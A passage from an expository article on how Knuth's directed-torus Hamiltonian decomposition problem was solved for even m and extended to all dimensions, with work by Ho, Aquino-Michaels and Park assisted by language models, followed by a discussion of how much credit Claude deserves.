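For even m, steps of 2 never mix even and odd values of j. One of the two special values is even and the other is odd, so a route meets only one of them. A route that starts with an even j runs through all the even values in m/2 trips and gains 1 in i. It needs m such rounds to close, and by then it has visited half of the m² vertices in layer 0. At m = 4, the pairs (i,j) are

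(0,0) → (0,2) → (1,0) → (1,2) → (2,0) → (2,2) → (3,0) → (3,2) → (0,0).

The odd values of j form a second loop of the same size, so cycle 1 splits into two loops of m³/2 vertices each. At m = 4, the rule produces loops of 64, 64, 32 and 32 vertices.

This is only one loop more than a decomposition needs, but a parity argument shows that the extra loop is hard to remove. All three of Exocija's return maps use j as a clock. For each cycle to be a single loop, the clock's step must be a unit modulo m, and for even m every unit is odd, so each cycle would have to bump j an odd number of times per trip. Each cycle makes m² trips, and together the three must use all m³ arcs that bump j, so their bumps per trip must add up to m (in Exocija's rule they are 1, m−2 and 1). Three odd numbers cannot add up to an even number, so no rule for even m can give all three cycles the same clock and make each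 of them a single loop.

### The parity theorem

Park's theorem is more general and uses the sign of a permutation. If no routes merge, each cycle of a direction rule is a permutation of the vertices that sends every vertex to the next one on its route. Any permutation can be made by a series of swaps of two items. Its sign is +1 if the number of swaps is even and −1 if it is odd. Different series can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all even or all odd.

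A loop of ℓ vertices can be built from ℓ−1 swaps, so a permutation of all m³ vertices with c loops can be built from m³−c. When m is even, m³ is even, so the sign is +1 if c is even and −1 if c is odd. Multiplying the signs of the three cycles shows whether the total number of loops is even or odd. The totals for m = 4 are as follows.

| Rule | Loops in cycles 0, 1 and 2 | Total | Product of signs |
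|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious rule | 16, 16, 16 | 48 | +1 |
| Claude's rule | 2, 3, 5 | 10 | +1 |
| Park's odd rule | 1, 1, 6 | 8 | +1 |
| Exocija's rule | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | +1 |
| Any decomposition | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −1 |

The obvious rule has 3m² loops, so its product is +1 for every even m. A decomposition has three loops, so its product is always −1. The theorem states that exchanging arcs between two cycles, as Park did to build his odd rule, never changes the product.

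An example at m = 4 shows why. It starts from the obvious rule and exchanges the arcs of cycles 0 and 1 at the four vertices of layer 0 with k = 0, which are 000, 130, 220 and 310. These vertices form a ring, in which cycle 0's arc from each vertex leads to the same place as cycle 1's arc from the next. For instance, cycle 0 goes from 000 to 100, and cycle 1 goes from 130 to 100. The exchange therefore rotates one cycle's destinations one place round the ring and the other's one place in the opposite direction. Each rotation takes three swaps, so both signs change but their product does not. Cycles 0 and 1 each had 16 loops, and in each the exchange joins the four with k = 0 into one, leaving 13. The total for all three cycles falls from 48 to 42, which is still even.

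Every permitted exchange consists of one or more such rings. A ring of ℓ vertices changes each of the two cycles by ℓ−1 swaps, so either both signs change or neither does, and the product of the signs stays the same. Therefore, no series of exchanges can turn the obvious rule into a decomposition when m is even. This obstacle doesn't exist for odd m, because the obvious rule and a decomposition both have product +1.

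The theorem rules out one method: starting from the obvious rule and exchanging arcs between two cycles at a time without ever letting a route merge. It does not rule out decompositions, which Stappers had already found for the seven even values from 4 to 16. It also leaves open writing down a rule directly, starting from a different rule, or changing all three cycles at once.

It does imply that no rule can work for even m if the arrangement in each layer depends on a single coordinate. Claude's rule, Exocija's rule and Park's odd rule all have this property.

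Suppose the arrangement in a layer depends only on j. If a cycle bumps j at the vertices with one value of j, it sends them all to the next value. It must then also bump j at the layer's vertices with that next value, or two of its arcs would lead into the same vertex. Repeating this argument for each value of j shows that a cycle bumps j either everywhere in the layer or nowhere. One cycle therefore bumps j throughout the layer, and for each value of j, one of the other two cycles bumps i and the other bumps k.

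Exchanges can build any such layer from the obvious rule. Exchanging whole cycles across the layer first makes the right cycle bump j. The other two cycles are then exchanged at whichever values of j require it, which is allowed because neither bumping i nor bumping k changes j. The same holds for a layer that depends only on i or only on k. If every layer is of this kind, the product of signs is still +1, and the number of loops cannot be three.

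Every decomposition for even m must therefore have at least one layer whose arrangement depends on two coordinates together, so the pattern Claude used for odd m cannot work for even m.

### The second session with Claude

In the first session, Claude had found decompositions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no pattern linking them. Stappers tried again on 2 March, for about four hours. The next day he told Knuth that Claude had made some progress but had not fully solved the even case. Claude's final program sets up part of a layered construction similar to the one for odd m, then runs a search to fix what is wrong with it. Claude ran many programs based on simulated annealing and backtracking, and spent the last part of the session mostly speeding up the search instead of looking for a construction.

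The search became much faster after Stappers suggested CP-SAT, which found solutions within seconds. CP-SAT is a solver in OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation toolkit. The user describes the unknowns and the conditions on them, and the solver searches for a solution. One built-in condition, AddCircuit, requires a set of chosen arcs to form a single closed route, as each of the three cycles must, whereas an annealing program has to find and repair short loops by trial and error.

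Knuth does not report any technical suggestion like this from the first session. The suggestion improved the search but did not lead to a general rule.

### Ho's rule

On 4 March another of Knuth's friends, Ho Boon Suan in Singapore, sent him a program generated by OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-codex. It gives a decomposition directly, without a search, for every even m from 8 upwards. Ho had tested it for all 97 even values from 8 to 200 and for a number of random even values between 400 and 2,000. Knuth was impressed by the scale, since the graph for m = 2,000 has 8 billion vertices. Ho thought the pattern was far more chaotic than the one for odd m and doubted it would be easy to prove by hand.

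He then gave the task to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released. His prompt linked to Knuth's note and asked for a rigorous proof that the program always yields three cycles of length m³, some insight into why it works, and any simpler constructions. The model produced a 14-page paper dated 6 March, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), which contains the proof and an explanation but no simpler construction. Ho told Knuth that the paper was entirely the machine's work and that he had not edited it.

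The rule itself has an easy part and a hard part. Let h = m/2.

- In layers 0 to m−3, it is the obvious rule.
- In layer m−1, cycle 2 bumps i. Cycle 0 bumps k and cycle 1 bumps j if i is h−1 or h, and otherwise they do the reverse.
- In layer m−2, the arrangement comes from a table of 39 lines. The conditions involve both i and j, and some lines also depend on whether m is a multiple of 4.

At m = 2,000, the obvious rule therefore applies at 99.9 percent of the vertices. Yet exchanging arcs cannot turn the obvious rule into this one, because the product of signs is different. The last layer depends only on i, so it cannot cause the difference. The difference must come from layer m−2, which is also where the rule becomes complicated.

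### How the proof for Ho's rule works

*A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* starts from return maps to layer 0, as the proofs for odd m do. If every layer followed the obvious rule, each return map would leave every vertex where it is. The last two layers, which the paper describes as a small "splice gadget", must turn each return map into one long loop.

Cycle 1 is the easiest to follow. In the first m−2 layers it bumps j, which changes neither i nor k. In the last two layers it usually bumps j and then k, so a trip normally raises k by 1. When k reaches m−1, it usually bumps i and then k instead, so i rises by 1 and k returns to 0. This is an odometer again, with k as the fast wheel. Only the four values of i around the middle, from h−2 to h+1, break the pattern. At m = 8, cycle 1 meets layer 0 in this order:

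| Value of i | Values of k, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The route completes each row before moving to the next, then returns from the last row to the start of the first. All 64 pairs are in one loop, so the cycle has 512 vertices.

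The rows for i = 2 and i = 5 also use steps of 2. A fixed step of 2 cannot reach every k when m is even, so the rule makes a local exception. For i = 2, the route goes 0, 2, 4, 6, and another step of 2 would return it to 0. The rule instead moves it from 6 to 7, and steps of 2 then take it through 1, 3 and 5.

Cycles 0 and 2 are harder because their routes do not finish one row before moving to the next. In both cycles, the vertices of layer 0 again fall into m rows, numbered from 0 by j for cycle 2 and by k for cycle 0. The return map sends most places in row 0 straight to the next place in the same row. From the other three places, the route travels through all the other rows before it comes back. These three excursions divide each of those rows among them. The proof has to show that they cover the rows completely without overlapping, and that they return to row 0 in places that join everything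 into one loop.

The second part requires keeping track of the order of the three excursions, A, B and C. In cycle 2, each ordinary row rotates their order, bringing the last to the front. The rows in the middle exchange the second and third. There are as many rotations after the middle as before it, counting one adjustment where the second half begins. A rotation, then the exchange, then another rotation has the same effect as the exchange alone. The rotations therefore cancel in pairs, working outwards from the middle, and the final order is A, C, B however large m is.

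The last two rows then send the excursions back to row 0. If h is odd, the route visits the places in row 0 in their natural order. If h is even, it visits two neighbours in reverse. At m = 8 the order is 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7. Each order is a single loop, so cycle 2 is Hamiltonian. Cycle 0 works in a similar way, but there the order differs from the natural one when h is odd. At m = 10 it is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 5, 9.

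The paper leaves much routine checking to the reader, who must confirm several statements by substituting into the 39-line table and working through the cases. A slip in one of these cases is easy to miss in a written proof, but Ho's tests protect well against it. The same types of row recur for every m, and the table distinguishes only between multiples of 4 and other even numbers, so any wrong line would very probably have shown up among the 97 values of m tested, which went up to 200.

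Ho's rule starts at m = 8, and the examples that Stappers and Claude had found cover m = 4 and m = 6. Together with Claude's rule for odd m, these results answer Knuth's original question for every m greater than 2. Knuth announced in his version of 6 March that the even case was no longer in doubt, but he did so in an addition at the end and left the statement that the problem "remains open for even values of m" in the main text. A reader who stops at the salute to Claude could easily conclude that the even case is still open.

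### Aquino-Michaels and his two agents

The same version of the note reports a simpler even rule from Keston Aquino-Michaels. He worked with two language-model agents, one based on GPT and the other on Claude, which shared their data. Knuth describes their skills as complementary. The agents produced a new decomposition for odd m and one for even m that Knuth calls elegant and considerably simpler than Ho's. Park lists this work as independent of his own and says it combines the constructions with computational exploration.

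Aquino-Michaels wrote up the results in a 20-page paper, *Completing Claude's cycles*, whose subtitle calls the method "multi-agent structured exploration". The paper also analyses how the models interacted, which was the part Knuth valued most.

Exocija had also used GPT and Claude together, but he passed text between them by hand. Ho used two OpenAI models one after the other. The first wrote the program and the second proved it correct, so the even case did not require two models working together. Having models work together may have helped Aquino-Michaels find a simpler rule, but he and Ho also used different models and methods, so we can't tell from comparing them how much sharing data contributed.

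### Park's construction

Park's paper covers every m ≥ 3. It uses the five exchanges for odd m, a new rule called Route E for even m ≥ 6, and a printed table for m = 4. Park designed Route E directly because he had proved that exchanges from the obvious rule could not work. Route E changes the obvious rule only in the first three layers.

| Layer | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
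|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | most vertices | j | k | i |
| s = 0 | on the line j = 1 | j | i | k |
| s = 0 | on the line k = 0 | i | k | j |
| s = 0 | on the line i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = 1 | i = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = 1 | i ≠ 0 | k | i | j |
| s = 2 | j = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = 2 | j ≠ 0 | i | j | k |
| all others | none | i | j | k |

The table leaves out some corrections in layer 0, at the ends of the three lines and at two single vertices. For some values of m, there is also a fourth line. Layers 1 and 2 each depend on one coordinate, so the difference in sign must come from layer 0. In Ho's rule, it also comes from a single complicated layer.

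Away from the special lines, each return map always takes the same step. In the coordinates i and k, cycle 0 lowers i by 2 and raises k by 1, cycle 1 raises both by 1, and cycle 2 raises i by 1 and lowers k by 2. The coordinate k can serve as a clock for cycles 0 and 1, but not for cycle 2, because its step of −2 in k is not a unit. For cycle 2, Park instead uses i+k, which falls by 1 at each regular step.

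The usual steps alone would bring a route back to its start after m trips. They divide layer 0 into m separate tracks, which Park calls lanes, with m vertices in each. The special lines move a route from one lane to another. Park therefore only needs to know the order in which the route visits the lanes, which he finds by using a return map a second time. He picks one vertex in each lane as a marker and records only the trips that end at a marker. The two return maps reduce the problem from m³ vertices to the m² in layer 0, and then to m markers.

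For cycle 2 at m = 6, the markers are the vertices of layer 0 with i+k = 0, so i alone identifies each one. The route visits them as follows.

| Marker | Trips to the next marker | Next marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |

The six markers form one loop, and the trips add up to 36, the number of vertices in layer 0. The route therefore visits every vertex in that layer before closing, so cycle 2 is Hamiltonian. For general even m, there are 1, m−1 and 2m trips for markers 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and m trips for each of the remaining m−3 markers, which add up to m².

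Cycle 1 presented a further difficulty, which comes from the number 3 instead of 2. With only the three lines in the table, the route usually moves from marker x to marker x+3. At m = 8 this works, because the exceptions near the end lead from one run of threes into the next:

0 → 2 → 5 → 1 → 4 → 7 → 3 → 6 → 0.

At m = 10 the same rule gives three loops, one through the markers 0, 2, 5, 8, one through 1, 4, 7 and one through 3, 6, 9. It also gives three loops at m = 16, 22 and every larger m that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6. The other two cycles are Hamiltonian, so there are five loops in all. Because five is odd, the parity theorem is no longer the obstacle.

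Park deals with these values of m by adding the fourth line, at i = 1 in layer 0. It changes the usual movement from 3 to 2 for even markers and to 6 for odd ones, and this interleaves the three loops. At m = 10 the new order is

0 → 2 → 5 → 1 → 3 → 9 → 7 → 4 → 6 → 8 → 0.

Park also checked whether the fourth line was necessary and found that the small corrections at the ends of the lines are not enough without it. If one removes the fourth line but keeps the other corrections for these values of m, two different markers in cycle 1 lead to the same next marker, and the same fault appears in cycle 0.

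Route E is designed for m ≥ 6, which leaves m = 4. A single example is enough for that case, and Park prints the bumps for all 64 vertices. Anyone can follow the three routes from 000 and confirm that each returns after 64 steps.

The written proof for Route E is long. Cycle 2 has one formula for every even m, but the other two cycles need separate formulas depending on the remainder of m modulo 6, and the proof for cycle 0 splits further by the remainder modulo 12. Park asks whether a more uniform argument could replace most of this case analysis. He also translated the odd argument and Route E into Lean, so the length of the written proof matters much less. He used language models to help with the writing and the code, and says he verified all the mathematics himself.

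AI systems continued to work on the problem after people had solved it with and without AI. On 31 August, Google (2026) listed "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" among seven open problems solved by teams of agents running its model Gemini 3.7 Flash, and said that Lean had verified the result. The answer for the three-dimensional graph in Knuth's note had been known since March.

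## From three dimensions to all dimensions, April to September 2026

Knuth asked about three coordinates, but the same question can be asked for any number d of coordinates. The graph D_d(m) has mᵈ vertices, each with d outgoing arcs, and a decomposition divides all the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. Between April and September 2026, Park extended the answer in steps. His September theorem covers every d ≥ 2 and every m ≥ 3.

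### Dimensions 5 and 7

Solutions in some dimensions follow from solutions in smaller ones. In D₄(m), the first two coordinates form a copy of D₂(m), and so do the last two. The two-coordinate rule divides each copy into two loops of m² vertices. Pairing each loop from the first copy with a different loop from the second gives two m² × m² grids, and the same rule divides each grid into two Hamiltonian cycles of D₄(m), for a total of four. This argument works for any composite number of coordinates if the problem is already solved for its factors, but a prime number of coordinates needs its own construction.

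In April, Park (2026) solved dimension 5 for odd m in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus*. In every layer except one, each cycle bumps a fixed coordinate. In the exceptional layer, the choice depends on which of the five coordinates are zero after an adjustment to the last one. The rule treats the coordinates symmetrically, so Park had to follow only one of the five cycles. For m = 3, he printed that cycle's full return map, listing all 81 vertices of layer 0 in order.

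Dimension 7 followed in May, in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (Park, 2026). In the construction for odd m ≥ 7, each layer assigns seven types of move, one to each cycle. One of these types must occur in every cycle a number of times that is a unit modulo m, and therefore at least once. Each layer assigns it to only one cycle, so it occurs m times in total, which is too few for seven cycles when m is 3 or 5. For those two values, Park found rules by computer search. Each case has seven return maps, which are loops of 729 vertices for m = 3 and 15,625 for m = 5. He relied on Lean to check them because checking the larger ones by hand is impractical.

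Park expected dimension 11 to be much harder, since a rule based on which coordinates are zero would have to cover about 2,000 combinations. Later that month he avoided this problem by proving, in *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori at odd moduli* (Park, 2026), that for odd m a solution in b dimensions gives one in 2b+1 dimensions, provided b is at least 5. Dimension 11 therefore follows from dimension 5, and dimension 13 from dimension 6. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 solved directly, products and this result give solutions in every other dimension.

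The proof was long and combined several unrelated constructions. In June, Park's *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* (2026) replaced nearly all of it with a single operation, coordinate splitting. The September proof is also based on coordinate splitting.

### Coordinate splitting

The method starts with a ring of m vertices, numbered 0 to m−1, and d labelled copies of each arc from x to x+1. Each of the d cycles, numbered from 0, follows its own set of copies. Every cycle is a single loop and together they use every arc, but each vertex has only one coordinate.

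A split replaces x with two coordinates, u and z, whose sum is x modulo m. Where a cycle used to bump x, it must now bump u or z, either of which raises x by 1. The choice may depend on the old vertex, but it is the same at all m new vertices that replace it.

When a cycle goes once around its old loop, x returns to its starting value and z rises by the number of old vertices at which the cycle bumps z. As in Park's clock-and-carry test, the new cycle is a single loop, m times as long, exactly when this total shift is a unit modulo m.

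With d = 2 and m = 3, two cycles go around the ring 0 → 1 → 2 → 0. At each ring vertex, one cycle must bump z and the other u. Suppose cycle 1 bumps z at x = 0 and cycle 0 bumps z at x = 1 and x = 2. Cycle 1 then has a total shift of 1 and cycle 0 a total shift of 2. Both are units modulo 3, so both cycles pass through all nine vertices. This is the two-coordinate rule described earlier, with u and z in place of x and y. If cycle 1 instead bumped z at all three ring vertices, its total shift would be 3, which is 0 modulo 3, and it would break into three loops.

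Three coordinates need two splits. At m = 3, the first split starts with three cycles on the ring and replaces x with u and k. Cycle 0 bumps k at x = 0, cycle 1 at x = 1 and cycle 2 at x = 2, so every total shift is 1. At each of the nine vertices, the other two cycles bump u. The second split replaces u with i and j, and one of those two cycles must bump j. The old value x is now the layer s = (i+j+k) mod 3. The following choice works.

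| Layer | Cycles that bumped u | Cycle that bumps j if k = 0 | Cycle that bumps j if k ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| s = 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| s = 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each layer has one vertex with k = 0 and two with k ≠ 0. Cycle 0 therefore bumps j at one vertex, and cycles 1 and 2 each bump j at four. All three totals are 1 modulo 3, so each cycle grows from nine vertices to 27, and together the cycles form a decomposition of D₃(3). Swapping i with j and cycle 0 with cycle 1 turns this decomposition into the rule that Park had built from five exchanges in March.

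In general, Park splits the copies of a coordinate as evenly as possible. Seven copies become four and three, the four become two and two, and so on until each coordinate has one copy. This takes d−1 splits.

### Why odd m is easy

Everything depends on choosing the bumps so that every cycle's total shift is a unit. Park makes the choices in blocks of m vertices at which the same cycles bump the coordinate he is splitting. Within a block he can use simple patterns:

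- Two cycles take turns. One bumps the second new coordinate at a single vertex of the block and the other does so at the remaining m−1, which adds 1 and −1 to their totals, modulo m.
- Three cycles take turns, at one, one and m−2 vertices, which adds 1, 1 and −2.
- A cycle bumps the second coordinate at all m vertices or at none, which adds 0.

For example, the totals can be 1, 1 and 3 for three cycles on a ring of five vertices. When m is odd, 1, −1, 2 and −2 are all units. Park shows in the September paper that totals chosen from these four values are always enough, even when a cycle appears in many blocks.

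Each split also produces the blocks for the next one, because the m new vertices above each old vertex all have the same choices and so form a block. The June proof can therefore repeat one argument d−1 times, and it covers m = 3 and m = 5 in dimension 7 without stored tables.

### The parity condition for even m

When m is even, every unit is odd, so 2 and −2 no longer work. Using only totals of 1 and −1 is not always possible either. In a block, the same number of cycles bump the second coordinate at each of the m vertices, so the block's contributions add up to a multiple of m, which is even. The cycles' totals can therefore all be odd only if the number of cycles is even.

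For d = 3 and m = 4, the first split would need three odd totals that add up to 4, which is impossible. For d = 4, the totals can be 1, 3, 1 and 3. These add up to 8, and two cycles bump the second coordinate at each of the four vertices.

After a few splits, the cycles may fall into groups that share no blocks for a given coordinate. The condition then applies to each group separately, since a surplus in one group cannot make up for a deficit in another. Park proves that when d is even, he can choose the bumps so that every group keeps an even number of cycles. This settles the problem for every even d and every even m ≥ 4.

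### Carrying one extra loop

An odd number of whole cycles fails the parity condition at the first split. For even m and odd d ≥ 7, Park therefore starts in three coordinates with one extra loop. Of the d cycles, d−1 are single loops and one consists of two loops. The total, d+1, is even, which allows the splits. Every loop with a suitable total shift remains one loop, so exactly one extra loop remains after the last split, and a final repair removes it.

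Three of the starting cycles form a rule for D₃(m) with the same fault as Exocija's rule for even m: two are Hamiltonian, and the third consists of two loops of m³/2 vertices each. The other d−3 cycles are Hamiltonian and use additional copies of the arcs. In three dimensions, the fault can be repaired by replacing the three cycles with a true decomposition of D₃(m). It is harder to make the same repair work after further splits have lengthened all the loops.

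A repair changes the arcs at a chosen set of vertices, so it cuts the old loops there and reconnects the pieces. If every old loop passes through at least one of these vertices, the number of loops after the repair depends only on the order in which the old loops visit them, not on the lengths of the pieces.

A careless split can change this order. Park gives the example of a loop with 12 vertices, numbered 0 to 11, in which the repair uses 0, 4 and 8. If a split with m = 4 adds shifts at vertices 1, 5, 9, 10 and 11, the longer loop reaches vertex 8 before vertex 4. To prevent this, he places all of a loop's shifts in one gap between two consecutive repair vertices. For example, if a loop has six vertices, numbered 0 to 5, and the repair uses 0, 2 and 4, a single shift can go at vertex 1. With m = 4, the loop grows to 24 vertices. All 18 new steps come between 0 and 2, so the order remains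 0, 2, 4.

The shifts must therefore avoid the vertices where the repair changes anything. Park designed the replacement rule to agree with the faulty one at four vertices, one on each loop, and used those vertices for the shifts in the first of these splits. The longer gaps leave room for the shifts in the later splits.

The repair is small in the graph D₇(4), which has 16,384 vertices. After the last split, six of the seven cycles are Hamiltonian and the seventh consists of two loops of 8,192 vertices each. Changing the arcs of three cycles at 39 vertices makes all seven Hamiltonian. A repair that started from the obvious rule would have to change each cycle at at least 4,096 vertices.

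### A shorter rule for even m in three dimensions

The replacement rule is also a new answer to Knuth's original question for even m, and it is much shorter than the ones from March. When m is not a multiple of 3, the rule is as follows, apart from a shift of the coordinates and a renaming of the cycles. As before, −1 stands for m−1.

| Layer | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
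|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | ijk is (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) or (1, −1, 0) | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | ijk is (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) or (−1, 1, 0) | j | k | i |
| s = 0 | elsewhere, only i is 0 | i | k | j |
| s = 0 | elsewhere, only j is 0 | k | j | i |
| s = 0 | elsewhere, only k is 0 | j | i | k |
| s = 0 | all other vertices | i | j | k |
| s = 1 | none | j | k | i |
| all others | none | k | i | j |

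If m is a multiple of 3, the last line applies to only three of the remaining layers, and the others follow the obvious rule.

At m = 4, cycle 0 meets layer 0 at these 16 vertices, written as jk, before it returns to 00:

00, 12, 20, 02, 11, 23, 31, 13, 22, 30, 03, 21, 33, 01, 10, 32.

Rotating the coordinates turns cycle 0 into cycle 1 and cycle 1 into cycle 2, so only one of them needs checking. Claude had tried for this kind of symmetry in its near miss, but the three rotated cycles collided. In March, Park had asked whether a more uniform argument could replace the many cases in his proof for even m. The new rule largely achieves this, because it covers m = 4 and its definition has only two cases.

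The method does not cover dimension 5, because it needs at least four additional cycles to supply copies of all three starting coordinates, and five dimensions leave only two. For m ≥ 6, Park uses a separate construction in which two cycles become Hamiltonian and the other three each consist of m loops. A final change on a two-dimensional set of vertices then joins the loops together. A variant of this construction covers m = 4.

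### How Park used AI, and what Lean checks

Park says in each paper how he used AI, and the models' share of the work grew quickly. For dimension 5, he used Claude Opus 4.7 to polish the writing, GPT-5.5 Pro to explore proofs and help design the rule for the exceptional layer, and GPT-5.5 Codex to draft the Lean code. For dimension 7, he credits GPT-5.5 Pro with a substantial role in the search for constructions and in the proof strategy.

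Park describes the May proof for all dimensions as the product of an extended collaboration with GPT-5.5 Pro. The model proposed versions of most of the main theorems, along with constructions, proofs and much of the text. Park chose the problem, decided which dimensions to tackle and in what order, looked for errors and selected what to keep. He does not list the model as an author and takes responsibility for every claim.

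The central idea of the later work also came from a model. Park reports that when he asked GPT-5.5 Pro for a shorter proof, it proposed splitting, along with a claim about choosing the bumps that was too general to be true. In a small counterexample, one cycle must be chosen at each of three vertices, but both options at every vertex are the same cycle. That cycle's total must then be 3, which is not a unit modulo 3. This led to the requirement that the choices come in blocks of m vertices, each with a fixed set of different cycles. Park rejected the false claim and checked the corrected proof. For the September paper, he used the newer models GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra.

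These accounts of who did what are Park's own. The correctness of the odd theorem does not depend on them, because Lean has checked the theorem for every odd m ≥ 3 and every d ≥ 2. The Lean proof from June, which GPT-5.5 Codex also helped write, follows the splitting argument but uses a simpler version of the theorem about choosing bumps, in which every block offers the same number of cycles.

### What follows from the theorem

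Park derives several results about other graphs and about paths. One is that if d directed graphs each have n ≥ 3 vertices and decompose into r Hamiltonian cycles, their product decomposes into dr Hamiltonian cycles. For example, three such graphs with ten vertices and two cycles each give a product with 1,000 vertices that decomposes into six Hamiltonian cycles.

The theorem also shows that d is the smallest number of arcs whose removal destroys every Hamiltonian cycle in D_d(m). Removing fewer than d arcs leaves at least one of the decomposition's d cycles intact. Removing all d arcs out of any one vertex is enough, because every Hamiltonian cycle uses one of them.

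Removing the arc into the same vertex from each cycle leaves d Hamiltonian paths that start at that vertex and share no arcs. No larger number is possible. In D₃(3), for example, four paths would need 104 arcs, but the graph has only 81. So for sides of equal length, the number of such paths grows without bound as d increases, which settles that case of the question Darijani and colleagues had left open.

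The theorem also applies to any d steps that a change of coordinates can turn into the usual single bumps. With two coordinates and m = 5, the steps (1,2) and (2,1) meet this condition because their determinant, −3, is a unit modulo 5.

### What remains open

The largest gap is products of cycles of unequal length. Some of these have no decomposition even with two coordinates. The 3 × 4 grid has no Hamiltonian cycle, and the 3 × 6 grid has one but does not decompose. Keating's criterion determines which products decompose for two coordinates, but Park leaves the question open for three or more unequal sides.

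Results about Hamiltonian paths cover more cases than those about cycles. In May, Park completed the proof that two Hamiltonian paths with no arcs in common exist whatever the lengths. In October, *Arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths in Cayley digraphs with a normal difference subgroup* (2026) extended the result for two kinds of step to many groups in which the order of the steps matters. The 3 × 4 grid has no Hamiltonian cycle, but it does have two Hamiltonian paths with no arcs in common, which together use 22 of its 24 arcs.

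Park's method does not always work for other sets of steps. He gives an example with two coordinates modulo 30 and the four steps (1,0), (15,16), (10,21) and (6,25). The method requires splitting the steps into two pairs, each of which can serve as a set of coordinates. All three ways of splitting them fail, one modulo 2, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. The graph may still have a decomposition.

Park also asks how small the final repair can be. His repair changes arcs at m³ − m² − 4m + 7 vertices, however large d is. For m = 100 this is 989,607 vertices, nearly all of the million in the three-dimensional graph where the repair originates. He asks whether on the order of m² vertices would be enough. A smaller repair that leaves the same four vertices unchanged would immediately improve the construction for even m in every odd dimension from 7 up.

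## How much of the result was Claude's own

Knuth opened his note by writing that Claude had "solved" his problem. When the note reached Hacker News on 3 March, readers soon argued about that word. A user called konne88 found the opening misleading, because Claude had only generated example solutions and Knuth had generalized them into a formal proof. Another user, famouswaffles, replied, "Claude solved it, Knuth developed the proof for the solution." Other readers gave most of the credit to brute-force computing. Kadin2048 (2026) read the note and described Claude's part as "pretty mechanistic".

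People who built on the result also credit it differently. The Formal Conjectures entry credits Claude with discovering the rule and Knuth with describing it. The opening paragraph of *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* credits the decomposition to Knuth and mentions Claude only in the title of his note. Pegg called it "Claude LLM's generalized rule" in *AI logic & Knuth's conjecture*, on Wolfram's community forum.

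### The rule and the proof

konne88's version is wrong on an important point. Claude's final program already worked for any odd m it was given, and Stappers had run it up to m = 101 before Knuth heard about it. Claude did the generalizing, and Knuth showed that the rule never fails.

The disagreement is about whether solving the problem means finding the rule or proving that it works. On Hacker News, iterance argued that research is about insight, and that a proof only verifies it. OneManyNone objected that Claude had found an algorithm and no proof. The dates suggest that finding the rule was the harder part, at least for Knuth. He had looked for one for several weeks, but his proof was online within three days of his hearing about Claude's rule. The proof was still needed to establish that the rule works for all odd m.

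AI Beat (2026) went further and wrote that Claude "did not — and could not — produce a proof". The evidence supports "did not" but not "could not". Knuth's wording asked for a decomposition, not a proof, and Stappers's next request was to continue with even m. The article also reports that Mikito Iwamasa built a complete Lean proof in mid-March with Opus 4.6's help. Iwamasa could have consulted Knuth's proof by then, so this doesn't show that the model would have found one alone.

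*A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* is better evidence about language models in general. It lists GPT-5.4 Pro as its only author, and the rule it proves is far more complicated than Claude's. GPT-5.4 Pro also had help, since Ho's prompt linked to Knuth's note, which explains how to prove the odd case. But it wrote the proof only a week after Claude's session, and no person edited it.

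### What Knuth and Stappers contributed

On a mailing list for the mathematics software SageMath, Guninski (2026) shared a news report about the result and predicted that AI would "own us all". Michael Orlitzky replied by asking what a monthly subscription to Donald Knuth costs. Orlitzky was joking, but a Claude subscription alone would not have produced the question or the proof. ayushnix (2026) also stressed the human groundwork, but was unsure whether Stappers had found the solutions for m = 4 to 16 himself and whether Knuth had written the proof. In his note, Knuth credits Stappers with the solutions and refers to the proof as his own.

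Stappers's influence on the session is harder to judge. One Hacker News user summarized the session as 30 or so explorations "with careful human guidance". Another, logicprog, thought this overstated Stappers's role and compared him to a manager who occasionally checks that work is continuing. Knuth's account of the odd case supports logicprog's view, since it mentions restarts and reminders but no mathematical suggestions.

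The prompt's wording and the progress file may have helped in less obvious ways, though. The prompt told Claude to "find" a general decomposition instead of asking whether one exists, so Claude had little reason to try to prove the task impossible. The progress file may have helped even more. Claude found its rule by returning in exploration 30 to a solution from exploration 20, in a session where restarts had destroyed other search results. If that solution survived because Claude had documented it, then Stappers's repeated reminders to document its work directly helped Claude find the rule.

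Neither kind of help pointed to the rule itself. Knuth and Stappers already had examples like those Claude's searches produced, but had not found a general rule in them. This is the strongest reason to credit Claude with the generalization, although their examples may have been less regular than the one Claude used.

### What the search supplied

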